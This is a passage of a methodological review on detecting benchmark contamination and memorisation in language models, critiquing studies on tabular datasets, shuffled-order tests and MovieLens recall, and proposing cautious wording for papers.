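The probe also does not measure how much familiarity with a dataset raises an ordinary test score. Garnelo and Czarnecki used it to decide which datasets to exclude. On the 11 datasets they kept, Claude was right 64% of the time. Its average score was 42% on a scale where always giving the most common label scores 0% and the best classical method scores 100%.

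Silvestri and colleagues warn in their abstract that performance on familiar datasets "may be substantially inflated", but they acknowledge that they did not measure inflation. Their multiple-choice completion questions also never hide the label column, so a correct answer does not show that a model remembers the value it would have to predict in a benchmark.

### Tabula-8B and its training tables

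Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) built their own training corpus for *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, so they could compare scores with the actual training data. The corpus, T4, contains about 4 million web tables and 2.1 billion rows. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on it to create Tabula-8B, which predicts one column of a table from the others. The model was trained only to predict the label, so it could in principle learn labels without learning to reproduce rows.

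Gardner and colleagues tested Tabula-8B on 329 public tables and looked for those tables in its training set, T4, by matching column names. At most a third had a possible match. Tabula-8B was not more accurate on these tables, and its lead over XGBoost, a standard tree-based method, was larger on the tables without a match. The team found no clear evidence that contamination affected the results.

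This comparison could easily have missed an effect. The researchers point out that their method tends to flag tables with generic column names, which are harder for the model anyway. Tabula-8B also trained on only about 8 billion of T4's 100 billion tokens. If those tokens were chosen at random and each flagged table appeared once in T4, the model would have trained on only about 9 of the roughly 110 flagged tables. Even a large gain on those nine would barely change the average for the whole group.

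They also tested how much column names help by replacing them with "X1", "X2" and so on. The original names raised scores by about 3 to 5 points with up to 16 examples in the prompt, and made almost no difference with 32. Because the prompt supplies the names, a model only needs to understand them, not recall them, to benefit, and it can do that for a table it has never seen.

In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully re-examined 165 of the 329 datasets and reached a more critical conclusion. They searched T4 for records from the datasets on which Tabula-8B did best, and found problems in eight of the top ten:

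- All 753 rows of a dataset on women's employment were in T4 with their labels. Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on it.
- Bitcoin price records appeared in up to four separate tables, including the closing price that the model had to place in one of four ranges. Four other financial datasets had the same problem.
- Tabula-8B scored 99.0% at naming a Pokémon's type. The researchers searched for the 98 test records that a comparison model got wrong, and found all of them in T4 with the correct type.
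- No records from a dataset of Peloton workouts were in T4. But the task was to name the day of the week for a given date, and 844 records from unrelated tables contained both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday".

These findings show that the answers were in T4, but not that this caused the high scores. Tabula-8B used less than a tenth of T4, so Gorla and Puduppully's claim that the model saw every row of the employment dataset during training does not follow. The employment records also include a row number, which would reveal the answer if the file is sorted by outcome. In the financial datasets, the prompt includes an adjusted closing price that is often nearly identical to the closing price. The Pokémon search did not include records that Tabula-8B got wrong, and those might have been in T4 too.

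Comparing Tabula-8B with a similar model provides better evidence. Gorla and Puduppully fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 50,000 general instructions without tables, then on 10,000 questions with four numerical ranges as possible answers. They tested this model and Tabula-8B on 26 other datasets with such questions, and measured how far each beat always giving the most common answer.

| Datasets | Number | Tabula-8B | Comparison model | Difference |
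|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices and other financial data | 12 | 66.1 points | 48.2 points | 17.9 points |
| Other data | 14 | 6.5 points | 6.7 points | −0.1 points |

Tabula-8B had an advantage only on financial data, which websites copy widely and which the researchers had found in T4. We would expect this if exposure raised its scores. But training on millions of tables may also have taught Tabula-8B to copy the adjusted closing price, which works for any stock. The 17.9 points are therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the effect of having seen the answers.

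On 119 datasets with ordinary categories as answers, exposure seems to have mattered much less on average. Llama 3 8B got 47.7% right, the version with general instruction training 58.6%, and Tabula-8B 63.5%. Training on tables accounted for 31% of Tabula-8B's improvement over Llama. Excluding five contaminated datasets lowered that share only to 27%.

*FlexTab* (2026) describes a newer table model trained on real tables, and also reports "considerable" overlap between the training data and the tables used to test it. Its developers expect little effect, because the model is small, saw each table only a few times, and had to predict a randomly chosen column each time. They compared it with TabPFN, whose training data is all artificial and so can't contain the benchmarks. Most of the overlap was in benchmarks with many numerical columns, where FlexTab did relatively badly. This is evidence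 against a large gain from exposure, although FlexTab may simply be worse at numerical data.

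## What can partial recall support in a claim of benchmark contamination?

A model's recall of a benchmark's first rows is evidence only that it trained on those rows. Some researchers claim broader contamination because they tested only the beginning of a file.

### Asking for the first examples

In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* (2023), Sainz, Campos and colleagues checked nine language benchmarks by asking ChatGPT to generate "the first instances" of each. The prompt named the dataset, the file format and the split, which is the part of the benchmark used for training, validation or testing.

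The main example was CoNLL-03, a set of news sentences in which annotators labelled the names of people, places and organisations. ChatGPT reproduced the first training example exactly, with the right label on every name. It could also generate validation and test examples, and it copied an annotator's mistake that labels China as a person. The copied mistake is strong evidence of recall, because a model working out the labels itself would be unlikely to label China as a person. But the mistake is in the first sentence of the test split, so it is evidence of recall only for the start of that split.

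Sainz and colleagues called a model contaminated if it generated real examples with their labels, suspicious if it reproduced only characteristics such as the format or ID numbers, and clean if it did neither. For ACE05, a dataset that users have to buy, ChatGPT gave a plausible document ID in the right format and then made up an example. They took this as a sign that the model had seen the dataset, although it could have learned the format from documentation.

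They concluded that many of the benchmarks "were fed as training data to ChatGPT", but added that their prompts could provide "some clues" and that only access to the training data could settle the question. By their own definition, a model has memorised a dataset when it can generate a large part of it, so recalling a few opening examples does not establish memorisation.

The same article contains a counterexample to the stronger conclusion. Sainz and colleagues searched for CoNLL-03 in ROOTS, the public training corpus of the open model BLOOM, and found only the first sentence and its labels. If BLOOM could recite that sentence, it would count as contaminated under their rule, although its corpus contained only one of CoNLL-03's roughly 14,000 training sentences.

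The group's later position paper, *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023), proposes a better measure of the degree of contamination, the share of examples that a model generates correctly when given the examples just before them. This is essentially the row completion test applied to the whole file. For GPT-4 on Adult, the result of 0 out of 250 puts this share below about 1.2%, however well the model reproduces the opening. Sainz and colleagues leave open whether a model that cannot recite a benchmark might still have been trained on it.

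### Sampling examples from the whole split

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, avoided the bias towards first examples by drawing ten examples at random from each split. They gave the model the names of the dataset and split, the beginning of an example and its label, if it had one, and asked it to complete the example. In their best-performing method, GPT-4 compared each answer with the original, and they called the entire split contaminated if at least one answer matched exactly or at least two nearly matched.

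"Time Travel in LLMs" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for contamination on 14 splits from seven datasets, using GPT-4 to judge whether their completions matched the original text. A split counted as contaminated if it produced one exact match or two near-exact matches. The results agreed with those of two human experts on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 13 for GPT-3.5. The experts applied the same rule, so the agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognise a match, but not that the rule correctly identifies what was in the training data.

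First-example prompting did worse in Golchin and Surdeanu's comparison. GPT-4 gave only characteristics of the datasets, never the requested examples, so the method labelled all 14 splits suspicious. They suspect that GPT-4's safety filters blocked the output.

One match does not support their conclusion about the entire split, although their sampling is an improvement. If a model completes one of ten random examples, the best estimate is that it can complete 10% of the split, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 45%. To support the rule, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on some of the training examples from three datasets and then obtained at least one exact match from each. This shows that the method can detect exposure, but applying the rule would have led to the false conclusion that the model had seen each entire split, when it had trained on only part.

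Asking GPT-4 for the first rows of Adult and testing it on randomly chosen rows would probably lead to opposite conclusions about contamination. The first test would indicate contamination if the model complied. The second would probably miss it, because ten random rows would include one of the first ten only about 0.3% of the time. Reporting either result alone would mislead readers about what the model can recall.

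Cutting examples at a random point can also let a model match table records exactly without having memorised them. If the cut in each of ten Adult records left only the last three values to predict, a model that always gave the most common ending would have about a 98% chance of at least one exact match.

A similar problem affects one of Golchin and Surdeanu's own examples. The first sentence describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." The correct second sentence is "The cat waited at the top." GPT-4 produced this sentence when the prompt named the dataset, WNLI, and a longer one when the prompt did not. But WNLI's second sentences replace a pronoun from the first with a noun, so a model that had learned this pattern could have produced the sentence without having seen the example.

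### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's examples in their published order than in other orders. A model trained on the file may have learned which example follows which. If the examples are in random order, there is no reason to expect a preference for the published order from a model that was not trained on the file.

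Their main test works as follows:

1. Divide the file into *r* blocks of consecutive examples, called shards.
2. For each shard, calculate the log probability that the model gives to the examples in their published order.
3. Shuffle the examples within the shard many times, and calculate the average log probability of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the average from the published order's value to get the shard's score, *s*.
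5. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the average score across all shards is above zero.

The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a corpus into which they had inserted ten test sets. They could not detect the sets that appeared once. For those that appeared ten times or more, the p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰. In further experiments, detection became reliable at about four copies.

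All of these were complete copies. Suppose instead that a model has memorised only the opening, so that the first shard has a score of *c* and the other shards have scores of zero. The t-statistic is the average score divided by its standard error:

```
average score       = c / r
standard deviation  = c / √r
standard error      = (c / √r) / √r = c / r

t = (c / r) / (c / r) = 1
```

A larger *c* raises the average score, but it also makes the scores more uneven, which raises the standard error by the same factor. So *t* is 1 no matter how well the model has memorised the opening. With 50 shards, the number Oren and colleagues used, *t* = 1 gives a p-value of 0.16, which is not significant.

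If the model has memorised *k* shards equally well and the others not at all, the same calculation gives *t* = √(*k*(*r* − 1)/(*r* − *k*)). The table shows the results for a file the size of Adult, divided into 50 shards of about 651 rows.

| Shards the model knows | Share of the file | Rows of Adult | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 651 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 4% | 1,302 | 1.43 | 0.08 |
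| 3 | 6% | 1,954 | 1.77 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 18% | 5,861 | 3.28 | Just under 0.001 |

Random variation between shards would change these values, but one memorised shard would still rarely produce a significant result. The order test therefore almost always misses recall of the opening alone, but a significant result is better evidence of wide exposure than a successful first-example prompt.

Oren and colleagues tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. From their experiments with inserted test sets, they infer that the models are unlikely to have seen most of these benchmarks more than two to ten times. This inference is reasonable for complete copies, but a model could have seen the opening examples thousands of times in tutorials and still produce a *t* of about 1. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out more complex forms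 of partial contamination.

They also describe a simpler version, which ranks the published order of the whole file against shuffled orders. This version could detect a memorised opening. If the opening makes the published order more probable than all of 100 shuffled orders, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. But the result would not show which part of the file was responsible, and the opening would have to raise the probability of the published order by more than the ordinary variation between shuffles.

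Researchers could better account for partial recall by testing the opening rows separately. They could compare the published order of the first ten rows with 1,000 shuffled orders, then run the sharded test on the rest of the file. Each result would apply only to the rows tested. For benchmarks with more than 5,000 examples, Oren and colleagues tested only the first 5,000. The same limit would exclude 85% of the Adult file.

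The order test cannot be used on many tables and models. It requires rows in random order, which Adult has but Iris does not, and access to the probability the model assigns to a text. The test can also miss memorisation when a model has memorised records without their order, as GPT-4 largely had with OpenML Diabetes.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, used the order test at a significance level of 0.001 and treated each significant result as contamination of the dataset. With 50 shards, such a result would require the model to know the order in at least nine of them, apart from chance variation. That supports a claim that the model knows much more than the opening, provided the examples were in random order. One of the flagged datasets, XQUAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If the tested file kept these questions together, even a model that had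 never seen it would assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

### Different recall for different files

A model may have memorised much of one file in a dataset and hardly any of the others. MovieLens-1M, a popular benchmark for film recommendation systems, has one file of film titles, one of user profiles and one of about a million ratings.

Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, tested nine models on all three files. They gave a model a film's ID number and asked for the title, or gave it a user's number and asked for that person's gender, age, occupation and zip code. For the ratings, they asked for the next film in a user's list. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for seven of the models. The last column shows how often a model's first recommendation was a film the user had rated in a withheld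 part of the data.

| Model | Film titles | User profiles | Next film | First recommendation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 16.5 | 9.4 | 28.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.5 | 17.4 | 8.9 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.1 | 15.3 | 8.3 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.7 | 13.3 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 |

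Di Palma and colleagues calculate these percentages over all the records in each file and don't mention any sampling. The percentages should therefore not depend on which part of a file the researchers chose, but they don't show whether a model recalls the first records better than later ones.

GPT-4o's title results are convincing evidence of memorisation, because general knowledge of films could not enable a model to match thousands of arbitrary ID numbers to the right titles. GPT-4o supplied 89% of the titles for the most popular fifth of the films and 64% for the least popular fifth, so its recall extends through most of the film list.

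The figures for users are doubtful. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, supposedly reproduced 11% of the profiles, including the zip codes, but only 2% of the titles. Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, tested the same model and the 3B version again, using a program to search for better prompts. The best title scores rose to 18% and 26%, while the scores for users and ratings were below 0.1%. For the smaller model, the number of matching users fell from about 660 to six at most. A drop this big suggests that the two studies scored the answers differently, although prompts can also make a large difference.

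*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) also found very little recall of ratings. It gave models all but the last film in each user's list and asked for the last one. Llama 8B was right for about 0.03% of users (roughly 2 people) and GPT-OSS for 0.22% (roughly 13). Di Palma and colleagues had reported 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on a somewhat different task, but they gave no guessing baseline.

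A single "memorisation rate" for MovieLens hides these differences. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) quotes rates of 12.9% for Llama 3.1 405B and 80.76% for GPT-4. The Llama figure is an average over the three files, while the GPT-4 figure is GPT-4o's score on titles alone. Averaged over the three files, GPT-4o's rate would be 35.6%. If every record counted equally, it would be 9.7%, because almost all the records are ratings.

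Claims about scores also depend on which file the model recalls. Recommendation benchmarks test whether a model can predict which films a user has rated, and those answers are in the ratings file. A model can recall the ID number for *Toy Story* without knowing which users rated it.

The figures from Di Palma and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that models with more memorisation recommend better. Llama 3.3 70B had lower recall than Llama 3.1 405B on every file, yet its first recommendation was correct more often. GPT-4o's recommendations were correct almost nine times as often as GPT-4o mini's, although the two models' recall of ratings differed by only about 2 percentage points. Larger models may be better at recommending films regardless of what they recall.

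### What counts as contamination?

Even researchers who agree on what a model can recite may disagree about whether to call the benchmark contaminated.

Silvestri and colleagues use the broadest definition of contamination, which counts any exploitable knowledge of a dataset, even if it does not raise the model's score. Their best argument is that a benchmark score is useful only if readers can assume that the test examples are new to the model. Without that assumption, readers cannot tell how much of the score reflects prior knowledge. They therefore see losing this assumption as the main harm, whatever the size of any gain in score.

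Prior exposure is worth reporting, but Silvestri and colleagues define contamination too broadly for the label to be informative on its own. A model can meet their criterion just by having learned which values are common. Someone who reads that the Adult dataset is contaminated cannot tell whether the model was trained on the documentation, recalls ten rows or has memorised the whole file. They partly address this by treating success against stronger baselines as stronger evidence. Their definition is also inconsistent with their abstract, which defines contamination as performance gains from prior exposure.

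Ronval and colleagues separate contamination with metadata, such as column names, from contamination with records, so readers learn what kind of information the model had. Metadata can matter in a benchmark. Sainz and colleagues similarly count exposure to a dataset's annotation guidelines as contamination, because detailed guidelines explain the task and often include examples.

Knowing a table's column names is arguably harmless in many evaluations, because the prompt supplies them anyway. Ronval and colleagues also apply their own distinction inconsistently. They classify a test about the values a column can take as a test of memorisation, and their contamination score combines metadata with records.

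People who use benchmarks to choose a model may care only about inflation, meaning how much higher the score is than it would be on new data from the same source. On this view, exposure that doesn't raise the score is harmless. For example, GPT-4 recalls much of OpenML Diabetes, but this seems to have barely raised its score.

Score inflation is harder to measure than recall, and the result depends on the prompt. Silvestri and colleagues point out that a model may have retained information that a particular evaluation fails to elicit, so a different prompt could produce a larger gain. A finding of no inflation therefore applies only to the evaluation that produced it.

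Under the first two definitions, Adult is contaminated for GPT-4, but under the third there is no good evidence that it is, because changing the digits did not lower GPT-4's accuracy. This disagreement is mostly about what "contamination" means, so a paper can avoid it by reporting exposure, recall and inflation separately.

It also matters which records a model has seen. According to Sainz and colleagues, seeing the labels of the test split invalidates an evaluation completely. A model that has seen the training labels can still be compared fairly with other models trained on them, but the exposure undermines a claim that it learned the task from a few examples in the prompt. Many tables have no official splits, and researchers choose their own test records from the whole file, so any row a model recalls could be a test row.

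### From evidence to claims

The table shows the strongest claim that each kind of evidence supports, assuming the researchers have ruled out guessing and used an exact copy of the file.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the exact column names | The model knows the table's layout | That its training data contained any records |
| The model recites the first rows | Its training data contained those rows in some form | That its training data contained later rows or the complete file |
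| The model recites some random rows | It can recite roughly that share of the file | That its training data lacked the other rows, or that recall raises its score |
| The model recites random test rows with their labels | It has seen some of the test answers, so its score on those rows is not a fair test | How much of its total score comes from recall |
| The model's score drops on altered data, while a conventional method's does not | Its original score depends partly on familiar details of the original data | That it can recite rows, or that a model without a drop has not seen the data |

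A correct label for a test row is not enough to show contamination, because the model may have predicted it. The model also has to reproduce the rest of the record.

Different kinds of evidence can be combined only if they concern the same records. If a model recites the first rows of a training file and also does well on the test file, the recitation does not explain the test score. GPT-4's recall of random Titanic rows and its drop in accuracy concern the same file, so together they support a claim that recall raised its score.

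If a model fails to recite a dataset, researchers can conclude only that they found no recall with the prompt they used, because the model may still be contaminated. Ronval and colleagues advise researchers to check a model before evaluating it, and suggest that a model that passes their check can be used without biased results, but they also warn that their tests miss some contamination. Silvestri and colleagues are more cautious, writing that their method can show contamination but never its absence.

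### Registries

Public registries collect evidence so that other researchers can check a benchmark before using it. Sainz and colleagues started the *LM Contamination Index*, but they warn that it is incomplete and ask users to run a small test of their own. A larger database came out of a 2024 workshop. Its first summary, the *Data Contamination Report* (2024), covers 566 entries on 91 contaminated sources, submitted by 23 contributors, and the database remained open to new entries.

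Contributors to the database state what percentage of each split is contaminated. Random rows can be used to estimate recall for such an entry, but first rows can't, because they are not a random sample. Someone who finds only first-row recall should leave the percentage blank and describe the rows instead of entering 100%. Silvestri and colleagues' registry has only a tick or a cross for each model and dataset, so it cannot record partial recall.

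Newer detection methods can have the same limitation. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) add examples from a dataset to the prompt and measure how the model's confidence changes. The examples usually raise its confidence on unseen datasets but may lower it on datasets it was trained on. Because the method produces a result for the dataset as a whole, a researcher would have to apply it separately to the first rows and the rest to find out whether only the opening is familiar.

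Silvestri and colleagues recommend making contamination checks as routine as significance tests. They want researchers to disclose the exposure, treat the scores as possibly too high and make weaker claims about generalisation, rather than discard familiar datasets. For partial recall, that disclosure should also include the part of the file tested, the copy used, the prompt and the number of attempts.

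### Wording for a paper

Suppose researchers find that a model recites Adult's first rows but completes none of 250 random ones. They could write:

> We tested [model and version] on the Adult training file (32,561 records, checksum [value]). Given the column names and the first records, the model reproduced the next seven records exactly, including their survey weights. We then chose 250 records at random from records 16 to 32,561 and showed the model the 15 records before each one. At temperature 0, it completed none of them. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of records it can complete with this prompt is 1.2%. We conclude that the model's training data contained the opening records of this file in some form, but we cannot tell whether it contained the complete file. We excluded the first 100 records from our evaluation and did not measure whether other knowledge of the dataset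 raised the model's accuracy.

An abstract has room for only one sentence on contamination, such as "The model reproduces the opening records of Adult, but we found no verbatim recall of randomly chosen records." This is safer than "Adult is partially contaminated", which some readers would take to mean that the model was trained on a substantial part of the test data.

The phrase "in some form" allows for tutorials and reformatted copies. If the researchers did measure the effect on accuracy, they should change the last sentence of the longer version to report the difference with its confidence interval and name the altered or unpublished records they used for comparison.
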